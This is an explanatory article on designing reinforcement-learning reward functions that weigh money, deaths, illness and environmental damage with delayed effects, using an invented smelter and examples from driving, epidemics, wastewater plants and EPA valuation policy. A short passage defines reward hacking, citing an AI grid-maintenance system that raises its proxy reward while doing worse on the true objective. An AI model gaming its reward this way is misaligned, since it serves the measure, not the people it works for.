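# Specifying reward functions that mix money, health and environmental damage when effects arrive late

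## What a reward function is and what it has to state

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step of a system's behaviour. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions make the total of these numbers as high as possible. The system isn't given a list of correct actions, so its designers have to express everything they want from it through these numbers.

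A reward function for chess can simply give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Writing one is harder when the same decision saves money, puts people's health at risk and damages the environment, and harder still when some of the harm appears only years later. The function then has to combine dollars, deaths and ecological damage into one number per step. Someone must decide how many dollars count as much as one death, how much a damaged lake counts, and whether a death counts for less because it is 15 years away. Leaving the lake out of the function has the same effect as giving the damage a value of zero.

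### Policies, trajectories and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the system is in some situation, called a state, and takes an action that leads to a new state. The reward function turns the old state, the action and the new state into a number, the reward. Engineers who work on planning and control usually minimise a cost function instead, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. The system chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, with its outcomes.

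The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, possibly with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step after the first. Three rewards of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 give 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. With a factor of 1 they would give 30, and with a factor of 0 only the first would count. Because the factor applies per step, the discount over a given period depends on how long each step is. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and those 100 steps may be ten seconds of driving or three months of running a factory. The horizon is how far ahead the return counts effects. If the sum stops after a year, it leaves out later effects, whatever the discount factor.

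In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox distinguishes two discount factors that are easy to confuse. One is part of the task and determines how to compute the return when comparing policies, and therefore which policy counts as best. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, usually lower, that engineers choose to make learning more stable. If nobody separates them, a number chosen for stability can determine how much a death far in the future counts.

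Actions have uncertain results, so a learning algorithm is designed to increase the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories a policy might produce, weighted by their probability. The reward function therefore has to get the relative sizes of returns right, as well as their order. In an example from Knox, a drive that reaches its destination has a return of 10, a car that stays parked has 0, and a crash has −50. These returns rank the outcomes in the order people prefer. But a policy that arrives 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the parked car's 0, even though hardly anyone would accept that risk. For the parked car to have the higher expected return, a crash would have to score below −90.

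A reward function must therefore have the right distances between outcomes, as well as the right order. Only the proportions between those distances matter, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. So the function has to state what a death is worth relative to dollars or lakes, but not what it is worth in absolute terms.

### What the system and its designer can observe

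All this assumes that the state of the world is visible, which it seldom is outside of games. A physical system relies on instrument readings, which are incomplete. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, give examples of what is missing: wear on motors and joints, build-up in pipes and vents, and, for a system that recommends films or products, what the user is thinking. These hidden conditions look like drift, as when a pump slowly gets worse for no visible reason, or like chance, as when two robots of the same make behave differently.

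This is called partial observability. The mathematical description adds an observation function to the state, action and reward. This function gives the probability of each possible reading for each true state of the world. Since one reading may fit many states, a good policy has to use the history of readings, which often helps tell those states apart. For example, last month's records can show that the pump is failing.

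Partial observability also limits the reward. A computer can calculate a reward only from recorded data. A designer who cares about lung disease but has only a dust meter in the chimney will write a penalty on dust. A longer history of readings does not solve this problem unless information about disease enters the records at some point. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, count measurements that are unavailable during training among the standard obstacles to writing a reward function. Knox also includes outcomes that people value but the learning system cannot measure in his list of problems that still need work.

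### The true objective and the proxy reward

The true objective is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The system trains on a proxy reward, which only approximates that objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses r\* for the function that would express the designer's preferences over outcomes exactly, and r̂ for the approximation that the system optimises. The paper assumes that the two differ, on the grounds that human preferences are too complex to codify. Its argument applies whether a programmer wrote r̂ by hand or a neural network inferred it from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. In one of its examples, an AI system maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Those measures cover only the part of running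 a grid well that can be written in code. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective.

Shi and Knox call a reward function human-aligned if it ranks trajectories in the same order as a given set of preferences. Knox sets a stricter standard in his slides: the function should also rank gambles over outcomes as the people concerned would. The reward function in the driving example meets the first standard, since it scores arriving above parking and parking above crashing, but it ranks gambles incorrectly. The stricter standard is the relevant one wherever the harm consists of small probabilities of death.

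### Four difficulties

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) explains why such functions are hard to write. It reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and identifies four difficulties. It describes these as applying widely to other tasks, especially those in the physical world, whose effects can spread beyond what the designer considered.

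The attributes that matter in driving include progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car, such as through pollution and climate change. The designer has to find all of these, make each measurable, and combine them into one real number. Even a single attribute can mix units. The penalties for breaking traffic law are fines, hours lost with police and courts, and perhaps time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. Knox and colleagues suggest money as the common unit, but the designer then has to put prices on lives and health.

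Passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians, residents and society at large all have interests in how a car drives, and the weight each deserves may change with the vehicle and the region. The term "true objective" is misleading because it implies that there is only one. Designers can write several reward functions, or they can let the system observe its context so that a single function covers every case.

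In 2023 Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward function conforms to stakeholders' interests, and no written account of how designers usually judge one. As far as they could learn, designers usually train a system, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had worked this way. Eight teams from one field are a small sample, but three years later Shi and Knox still describe reward design as largely restricted to experts, who commonly proceed by trial and error. Knox is an author of both papers, so the later one is not independent confirmation.

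The last difficulty is delay. Much of the value of a drive becomes known only at its end, and learning is slower because it is hard to tell which of several thousand small actions contributed to it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that a system may take a very long time to come across any reward other than zero, and that experts commonly respond by replacing the original reward function with a more informative one. They usually do this through reward shaping, which adds reward that guides learning but is not part of what people want. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving publications, for instance a reward for staying close to the centre of the lane. They studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none stated which part of the reward described the task and which part was guidance.

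A toy problem from Knox shows why that separation matters. A system moves across a grid of cells and should reach a goal cell as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal expresses exactly this, because the return is then the negative of the travel time. A designer might instead give +1 for every step towards the goal, as an immediate hint. This changes the task, because the system can collect reward without end by repeatedly stepping away and coming back.

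Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had already listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory in 2019, including unspecified or multi-objective rewards and delayed feedback. They observed that the owners of a system often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise, and that training on one metric tends to reveal others that also need protecting. Their example of a long delay was a recommendation whose result may take weeks to arrive. A 2020 follow-up by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, added the example of medical treatments, whose effects may appear hours to months later. It also built the obstacles into simulated tasks, where two leading algorithms of the time failed quickly when several obstacles were combined, even in mild form. That result is weak evidence about the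 algorithms of 2026, but the two obstacles that concern the reward itself remain, because a better learning algorithm cannot supply a missing price or observe an effect before it occurs.

### An invented smelter

The following case is an invention, with round figures for easy arithmetic. A smelter has a scrubber, a device that cleans its exhaust gases. Each day an automatic controller either runs the scrubber or bypasses it. Compared with a day of running it, a day of bypass has these effects:

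| Effect of one bypass day | Size |
|---|---|
| Money saved | $20,000 |
| Chance of an immediate death | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths from polluted air, 15 years later | 0.002 |
| Damage to a lake | $2,000 |

An expected 0.002 deaths per bypass day means that 1,000 bypass days cause two deaths on average. If the controller bypassed the scrubber every day for a year, the smelter would save $7.3 million, and that year's pollution would cause an expected 0.73 deaths 15 years later.

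Suppose the designer simply adds the effects up in dollars. The reward for a bypass day, with a scrubber day as the zero point, is then

20,000 − 0.000001 × p − 0.002 × d × p − 2,000 × k

where p is the number of dollars that one expected death weighs, d is the share of that weight which a death keeps when it lies 15 years ahead, and k is how much a dollar of damage to the lake counts against a dollar saved. A controller that maximises this sum bypasses the scrubber whenever the result is above zero. The figures in the table settle nothing until somebody has chosen p, d and k.

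Measurements will not determine them. The saving appears in the accounts the same day. Each day of bypass carries a one-in-a-million chance of an immediate death, so daily bypass would cause one about every 2,700 years on average, and the controller will almost certainly never encounter one in training. The expected number of late deaths is 2,000 times higher, but they fall outside any training run that ends within 15 years. Even in a longer run, they would be a few among the town's ordinary deaths, and no record would link any of them to a particular day at the smelter.

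Whether the controller should bypass the scrubber depends on decisions that people have to make beforehand. They have to decide which effects belong in the table, and whether $2,000 covers all the damage to the lake or only the part with a market price. They have to put a price on a small risk of death and decide whether the 15-year delay lowers it. They also have to decide whether to add the effects together, since a designer could instead cap the expected deaths and let the controller save money only below the cap. Because nobody will see the deaths in time, they have to choose something measurable today, such as the dust in the exhaust, as a proxy and judge how far to trust it. The owners keep the $20,000 while the people downwind bear most of the risk, so it matters a great deal which group the designer asks.

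## Listing the outcomes that matter and deciding what to measure

Somebody had to choose which four effects to include in the smelter's table. According to Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, most people start a decision from the available options and think about what they want only when they weigh the pros and cons. He recommends stating what matters first, then looking for options and data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* gives an example close to the smelter. People who develop air pollution standards have usually compared parts per million of each pollutant, but the people affected would also bring up health, visibility and jobs.

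### From a wish list to fundamental objectives

A fundamental objective, such as preventing deaths, matters in itself, while a means objective matters only because it helps achieve a fundamental one. In Keeney's example of an oil pipeline, following safety procedures helps ensure sound construction, which prevents accidents and therefore deaths and environmental damage. A comparison of options should include the deaths and the damage but not a separate score for following procedures, because that would count the same benefit twice.

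In Keeney's procedure, people first write down everything they hope to achieve, then try to double the length of the list. Next they look for more items by thinking through possible options, consequences, limits and general categories such as health. Finally they ask why they care about each item. Shi and Knox, who build on Keeney's work, repeat this last question until the remaining objectives account for the whole list. In their driving example, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes are both ways of minimising cost.

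Asking why each objective matters could go on forever. A forum summary of Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* suggests stopping while the decision still includes all the actions that could affect the objective. Preventing deaths from smoke suits a decision about a scrubber, but "a good life for everyone in town" is too broad because housing, schools and much else also affect it.

For the smelter, the procedure might run like this:

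| First list | Why it matters | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use less electricity in the scrubber | Electricity costs money | Save money | Dollars per day |
| Keep dust below the legal limit | Fines cost money, and dust damages lungs | Save money; prevent deaths and illness | Dollars; deaths; days of illness |
| Get fewer complaints | People complain when they cough or the lake smells | Prevent illness; protect the lake | Days of illness; water quality |
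| Keep metals out of the lake | Metals kill fish | Protect the lake | Metal concentration; number of fish |

The last column gives a measurable quantity for each objective. Filling it in also shows that the original four effects leave out people who fall ill and survive.

### Who draws up the list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how completely people list the objectives that matter to them. Business students wrote down what mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made. They then saw a list of 28 possible objectives and ticked the relevant ones. The 62 students who completed the task correctly had written 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6. On average, 7.6 of the ticked objectives matched nothing they had written. This count may exaggerate the omissions, because students may tick objectives they care little about. But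 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they then ranked highest, and 10% had missed the most important one. A plant manager listing harms to strangers probably misses more, because the students were choosing for themselves.

Keeney advises asking each person separately and combining the answers, because people in a group fix on one another's ideas and produce a narrower range. At the smelter, the owners might mention electricity and fines, while residents might add coughing, fish and their jobs at the plant. Children and people who will move to the town during the next 15 years cannot take part, so someone else has to list their interests.

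If nobody lists a group's interests, harm to that group doesn't affect the reward unless it overlaps with something on the list. The same is true of damage to a lake that the designer leaves out. Keeney warns companies that ignoring stakeholders leads to long delays and failed projects. That gives a company a reason to consult people who can delay a project, but residents can't object to a risk of death 15 years away if they don't know about it.

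Consultation doesn't guarantee that an objective will be included in the reward function either. In his 2023 master's thesis, *Multi-objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for predictive maintenance of road networks*, Krachtopoulos lists the aims of governments, road authorities, contractors and road users. He writes that road authorities must put safety above all else, but his reward consists of maintenance costs, carbon emissions and costs to vehicle owners, with no term for accidents. The four groups also do not include people who live beside the roads.

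### Choosing variables from a causal graph

A finished list usually contains more variables than a designer can practically measure, and many of them overlap. Shi and Knox propose drawing the variables as points in a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The designer marks the variables that the reward must account for and gives every variable a cost, which may reflect the price of measuring it or poor data quality.

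A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. For the smelter, the simplest graph is a chain:

scrubber use → emissions → exposure → deaths

Suppose that logging scrubber use costs $1,000 a year, a dust meter in the chimney $5,000 and air monitors around the town $50,000. Deaths come too late to use in training, so we can't select them. Measuring scrubber use covers emissions, and through them exposure and deaths, so the cheapest selection is the scrubber log alone.

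That answer changes when the graph includes more causes. Some ore is dirtier than other ore, which affects emissions, and testing it costs $10,000 a year. Wind affects exposure, and a weather station costs $2,000. Scrubber use no longer covers emissions by itself. The designer can now cover deaths in several ways:

| Selection | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Scrubber use, ore and wind | $13,000 |
| Emissions and wind | $7,000 |
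| Exposure | $50,000 |

Emissions and wind are the cheapest. In a larger graph, an algorithm can find the cheapest cover by treating the arrows as water pipes and the variables as valves. Water enters at every variable that has no cause in the graph, and closing a valve costs as much as measuring that variable. The cheapest set of valves that stops all water from reaching the marked variables is the cheapest cover. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut, and standard algorithms find it quickly. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest cover is equivalent to finding a minimum cut. Where costs or causal links are uncertain, they suggest starting with the marked variables and replacing expensive ones with cheaper causes until the selection fits the budget.

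The coverage rule works only if the selected causes determine the effect. Shi and Knox assume that the designer can establish the causal links, but the algorithm cannot detect a cause that is missing from the graph. If the designer leaves wind out of the graph, the algorithm selects only emissions and wrongly reports deaths as covered.

Forgotten causes matter little if they vary independently of the controller's choices, because their effects average out. At the smelter, they may not vary independently. If electricity is most expensive on still winter days, bypassing the scrubber saves the most money on the days when smoke hangs over the town. A penalty based on the average harm per kilogram of dust would then be too low on the days when the controller chooses to bypass the scrubber.

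Measuring the wind is not enough to solve this. Shi and Knox multiply each selected variable by a weight fitted to people's judgments and add the results. The controller cannot change the wind, so a separate wind term adds the same amount whatever the controller does and has no effect on its choices. The reward needs a term for emissions on days when the wind carries them to the town or when there is no wind. Shi and Knox acknowledge that a weighted sum can handle such combinations only if the designer builds them into the variables. The minimum cut only selects variables, so it does not create these combinations.

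Their paper contains proofs and estimates of computing time but no experiment or field trial, so it does not show whether non-experts, the method's intended users, could draw an adequate graph.

### Missing and duplicated outcomes

Recent reward functions with missing outcomes are easy to find. The reward in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (2026) covers computing work done, electricity costs, carbon emissions and dropped jobs, but has no term for illness caused by air pollution from power stations.

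Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, built a controller that chooses among four levels of restrictions every ten days, from none to a full lockdown. They tested it in simulations based on intensive-care data from England. The reward function penalizes each occupied intensive-care bed, and it penalizes restrictions more heavily the longer they last. If more than 6,000 beds are occupied, a single large penalty replaces both.

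No term in the reward counts deaths. A patient who dies frees a bed and stops adding to the penalty, just like one who recovers, and someone who dies at home is never included in the calculation. Iannucci and colleagues developed the reward through simulations and discussions with experts. They call it illustrative and say that policymakers can change it, but anyone who uses it unchanged will also leave out deaths.

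The opposite error is to count one harm several times. If, for illustration, one expected death at the smelter is valued at $5 million however late it occurs, bypassing the scrubber for a day saves $20,000 and causes about $12,000 of harm, so the controller bypasses it. If the designer adds a dust penalty of $10,000 to represent the same late deaths, the harm is counted as about $22,000 and the controller runs the scrubber. The smelter then gives up $20,000 a day to avoid about $12,000 of harm, and the difference might have prevented more deaths elsewhere.

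A reward can include two variables on the same causal path if they represent different harms. Dust emissions could represent damage to the lake while exposure represents deaths, as long as the weight on dust excludes its effects on health. Shi and Knox also recommend measuring an objective in several ways when a system could easily manipulate a single measurement. The designer then has to divide the objective's weight among the measurements, or the reward will count the same harm more than once.

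The reward in *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalises new infections, severe cases and deaths separately, so a person who dies of the disease can count three times. That person also drops out of the economic part of the reward, which is defensible because lost income and a lost life are different losses.

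Zhang and colleagues' reward for recoveries is harder to defend, because people can recover only after being infected. If an infection subtracts less than the 1 point that a recovery adds, each person who catches the disease and recovers can raise the health score. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the weights. Their best controller held infections to about 300,000 in simulation, compared with 2.9 million in a simulation of Britain's actual measures, so the error evidently did not lead it to spread the disease. The same design might lead a controller to do so if the weights were different.

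### A wastewater plant with a life-cycle reward

In *Optimal control towards sustainable wastewater treatment plants based on multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid a narrow list of outcomes by using life-cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental effects of a process, including those of producing its energy and materials. They simulated a plant in Jiangsu, China, that serves about 10,000 people. One learning system controlled the oxygen level in the treatment tank, and another controlled the dose of a chemical that removes phosphorus.

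The life-cycle reward penalised energy use, greenhouse gases and eutrophication potential, which measures how much discharged nutrients can contribute to excessive algal growth. Chen and colleagues scaled each quantity by its range under random control, then weighted the three at 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26 respectively. They took the weights from an earlier doctoral thesis, whose nutrient category measured recovery from sludge rather than discharge into water. The reward also penalised breaches of discharge limits, abrupt control changes and high control settings.

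They compared four trained controllers with fixed settings. One minimised cost alone under the standard discharge limits, and the other three used the life-cycle reward under standard, looser and stricter limits. The table gives the differences from the fixed settings over ten simulated days, with cost in yuan and eutrophication potential in kilograms of phosphate equivalent:

| Controller | Energy (kWh) | Cost | Eutrophication | Greenhouse gases (kg CO₂ equivalent) |
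|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle, standard limits | −922 | −974 | +2 | −722 |
| Cost only, standard limits | −1,376 | −1,328 | +4 | −1,012 |
| Life-cycle, looser limits | −1,436 | −1,392 | +8 | −994 |
| Life-cycle, stricter limits | +4,388 | +5,486 | −10 | +3,730 |

Under the standard limits, cost-only control did better on cost, energy and greenhouse gases, and worse only on eutrophication. Pumping air into the tank uses electricity, so a reward based on cost already favored lower emissions. The discharge limits protected the water under both controllers. The life-cycle controller, which used the longer list of outcomes, kept 2 kg more phosphate equivalent out of the water than cost-only control, but it used 454 kWh more electricity and caused 290 kg more greenhouse gases. Energy and greenhouse gases carried almost three quarters of the weight in its reward, so it may not have found the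 best policy for that reward, but the published totals are not enough to tell.

The stricter limits improved the water but greatly increased energy use and emissions. A designer who had listed only water quality as an outcome would have judged the limits a clear success.

The life-cycle reward also counts electricity twice, once as energy and again in the greenhouse gas total, at 1.17 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Energy use makes up about a quarter of the greenhouse gas total. Asking Keeney's question would have revealed the overlap, because people mostly care about a plant's energy use for its cost and its emissions. Chen and colleagues chose the three quantities because they reflected the main concerns about such plants and the data were easy to obtain. The reward has no separate term for human health.

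Other designs for wastewater plants use a shorter list of outcomes. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) scores a benchmark plant by its water quality plus 0.3 times an operating cost index, with no separate term for greenhouse gases. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the life-cycle controller under the looser limits used the least oxygen and released the most nitrous oxide, a gas with 298 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Its electricity savings cut greenhouse gas emissions by more than the extra nitrous oxide added, but the cut would be smaller at a plant with cleaner electricity.

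## Putting a price on lives, health and environmental damage

A designer can put a price on every outcome and add up the prices, instead of borrowing weights from elsewhere as Chen and colleagues did for their wastewater plant. Electricity has a market price. For deaths, illness and damaged lakes, economists estimate what people would give up to avoid them, and governments publish some of these estimates for use in decisions about roads, medicines and pollution.

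### From a small risk to one death

The usual price for a death is the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. It doesn't measure what any particular person's life is worth. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $13 million.

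Economists usually get a figure like the $1,300 from wages or surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases as private decisions in which safety already matters. A wage-risk study compares the pay of workers whose jobs have different death rates. If workers who face an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 earn $1,300 a year more than otherwise similar workers, the result is again $13 million. Otherwise similar workers are hard to find because dangerous jobs also differ in hours, noise and job security. Some workers don't know the risk they run, and people who accept dangerous jobs may mind danger less than people living downwind of a smelter.

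Surveys can reach those people, including the retired, by asking how much they would pay for cleaner air or a safer car. But respondents don't have to hand over the money, and they often find it hard to tell very small risks apart. Someone who offers $100 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and the same amount to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, has in effect valued a life at $1 million in one answer and $10 million in the other.

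The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The department still uses its 2013 method, so the rise reflects higher prices and real incomes, not new evidence about how people weigh risks. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the department also told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. The same proportions today would give about $8.1 million and $20.1 million.

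European figures are lower. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recommended $3.6 million for the European Union, with a range from $1.8 million to $5.4 million, all in 2005 dollars. It drew these values from surveys and published them in its 2012 book *Mortality Risk Valuation in Environment, Health and Transport Policies*.

Such differences can decide what the smelter's controller does. Suppose the designer doesn't discount the late deaths and counts a dollar of damage to the lake like any other dollar. Bypassing the scrubber for a day saves $20,000, and the harm depends on the price of a death:

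| Price of one death | Immediate risk | Late deaths | Lake | Total harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 million | $13 | $26,000 | $2,000 | $28,013 | Run the scrubber |
| $14.2 million | $14 | $28,400 | $2,000 | $30,414 | Run the scrubber |
| $8.1 million | $8 | $16,200 | $2,000 | $18,208 | Bypass it |

The answer changes at about $9 million per death, which lies inside the range that the department's own test values would span today.

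### Years of life and illness

A price per death gives the death of a 30-year-old and the death of an 85-year-old the same value. Polluted air kills many people who are old or already ill, so some analysts price the years of life lost instead. If a life-year is worth $500,000 and each late death in the smelter example shortens a life by 10 years, one late death counts as $5 million, the price assumed in the previous section. A day's late deaths then count as $10,000 and the total harm is about $12,000, so bypassing the scrubber has the higher reward.

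The assumed prices of $13 million per death and $500,000 per life-year give the same total for a person who loses 26 years, but for someone who loses 10 years, the life-year price gives only $5 million. At that price, running the scrubber is worthwhile only if each late death takes at least 18 years of life. The argument for counting years is that a person who dies at 30 loses more than one who dies at 85. The arguments against are that people with few years left may value each of them more highly, and that counting years puts a lower price on polluting a street of pensioners than a street of young families.

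In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance that doubled the value of a statistical life for children. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026 and went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who had objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

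Health economists measure illness and early death on one scale using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One year in full health is one QALY, and a year with an illness counts as a fraction of one. To find that fraction, called a quality weight, researchers may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as 10 years with the illness. An answer of eight gives a quality weight of 0.8. A treatment that raises a patient's quality weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for 10 years produces 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs.

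The 2022 edition of the *Green Book*, the UK Treasury's handbook for judging public spending, values one QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. Suppose for a moment that each bypass day at the smelter also causes an expected 0.01 cases of a chronic lung disease, and that each case means a loss of 2 QALYs. At $500,000 per QALY, the illness adds 0.01 × 2 × $500,000 = $10,000 to the day's harm. The total rises from $12,000 to $22,000, so the scrubber now runs.

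A known defect of QALYs is that saving a disabled person's life counts for less than saving the life of someone in full health. Ten more years of life count as 7 QALYs for someone whose disability has a weight of 0.7, and as 10 for someone in full health. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars a federal research institute from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending treatments. A reward designer can avoid the problem by giving every year of life lost the full weight and using fractional weights only for illness.

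### Damage to the environment

Analysts often put a price on each tonne of pollution. They estimate how much a tonne raises the concentration in the air, how many people breathe that air, how many more of them fall ill or die, and what those harms cost. If a bypass day at the smelter releases 2 tonnes of fine dust and causes 0.002 expected deaths, each tonne causes 0.001 expected deaths, which at $13 million per death gives a price of $13,000 per tonne. The controller can then compute the penalty from the dust meter alone, though the price is only right for this town and its usual weather. Because the price already includes the deaths, the reward needs no separate term for them.

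The price per tonne of carbon dioxide is called the social cost of carbon. To estimate it, economists project population, income and emissions over a century or more, then run a climate model with and without an extra tonne of emissions. They estimate the damage the extra warming does in each future year through poorer harvests, heat deaths, flooding and other effects, and discount these yearly damages to a single present value. Most of the damage occurs far in the future, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published central estimates of $120, $190 and $340 for a tonne emitted in 2020, at discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%. The R Street Institute, an American free-market policy organisation, highlighted this dependence on the discount rate when it criticised a later EPA analysis that used about $220 per tonne at a 2% rate.

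A carbon price can also favor bypassing a pollution control. If generating the scrubber's electricity emitted 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, a price of $220 a tonne would add $2,200 a day to the cost of running it.

Damage to the lake has to be priced differently, and one option is to use the cost of dredging the metals from its bed and restocking the fish. If that costs $1.5 million after every 100 days of bypass, the damage is $15,000 a day instead of $2,000, and the scrubber runs even when a late death counts as only $5 million. Restoration costs are easier to defend than many other figures because contractors can estimate them. But they may be far above or below what the lake is worth to anyone, and they leave out what people lose before the repair is finished. They are also misleading if nobody intends to do the repair.

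Surveys can include people who never visit the lake but would pay to keep it alive. As with surveys about risk, though, the answers may barely change with the size of the harm. In the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the price per bird differed by a factor of about 90 depending on which question a designer used. A designer can't use answers like these to set a weight for each additional bird, although they may show that people care about birds.

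### What EPA changed in 2025 and 2026

For decades, the EPA put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses its air rules would prevent. Under President Biden, it estimated that a proposed rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and return up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, Newsday reports.

In its economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, EPA (2026) announces that it will no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It will still estimate the emissions, and it intends to return to dollar values once it has enough confidence in the modelling. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the analysis's publication to January 12, 2026.

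The turbine rule tightens the limits on nitrogen oxides for some new turbines and loosens them for certain large, efficient ones that run less than half the time. For 2025 to 2032, at a 3% discount rate, EPA estimates that the tighter limits will cost $19.4 million and the looser ones will save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mostly on fuel. The looser limits also allow more nitrogen oxides, and the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides elsewhere releases about 0.10 tons of ammonia for each ton removed. Both pollutants can form fine particles. EPA describes these harms and the health gains from the tighter limits but doesn't put a dollar value on any of them, so the reported net saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million would be the same however many people the pollution killed.

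The change for carbon began earlier, in June 2025, when EPA proposed to repeal limits on carbon emissions from power plants and put no dollar value on the climate damage in its analysis, according to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. The draft analysis for ending greenhouse gas limits on cars and trucks also left out climate effects. E&E News' *Inside EPA’s analysis for killing the endangerment finding* contrasts this with the first Trump administration, when EPA still used a social cost of carbon, though a much lower one. EPA ended the vehicle limits in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that the final analysis also omits the health effects of other vehicle pollutants, which the 2024 analyses had included.

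The omitted damages are large. *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA claims savings of more than $1.3 trillion from the vehicle repeal and roughly $310 billion from the power-plant repeal signed in September. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, puts the additional harm from air pollution at about $780 billion, excluding climate damage. That estimate covers power plants and light vehicles but not heavy trucks, so one can't simply subtract it from the savings. For the power-plant proposal alone, the institute's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* found that the damage to health exceeded the savings even without climate damage.

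EPA defends the change by saying that its earlier figures gave a "false sense of precision", often because it gave single numbers where a range would have been more honest. It cites uncertainty about how strongly low concentrations affect health, what a prevented death is worth and which discount rate to use. It especially criticizes national prices per ton, because the harm from a ton depends on local weather, chemistry and the number of people nearby. An agency spokesperson told Axios that not monetizing a health effect does not mean ignoring it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that EPA is attacking peer-reviewed methods it has used for decades.

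The objection to national averages is sound, and it applies to the smelter too, because a price per tonne calculated for a typical American town would be wrong for one where smoke collects in a valley. That is a reason to calculate a local price. The spokesperson's defence may hold for officials, who can read a paragraph about asthma next to a table of costs and take it into account, but it doesn't hold for a reward function, which can't include such a paragraph.

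Uncertainty alone doesn't justify leaving an outcome unpriced. If the designer believes that a day's delayed harm is worth between $10,000 and $40,000, with every value equally likely, the right figure for a controller that maximises expected return is the average, $25,000. The designer can also train the controller with $10,000 and then with $40,000 to see whether its behaviour changes.

### A driving reward in dollars

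Knox and colleagues propose a reward of this kind for self-driving cars. Their financial utility function would score a drive by how much it changes the expected net profit of everyone affected, from passengers to residents. It would value outcomes without a market price at what people are willing to pay for them, and deaths at the value of a statistical life. Because everything is in one currency, the designer needs no further weights. They knew of rewards expressed in money for share trading and tax collection, but none for driving. Some outcomes were easier to price than they expected, and they cite the value of a statistical life as an encouraging example. They did not build such a reward or train a car with it.

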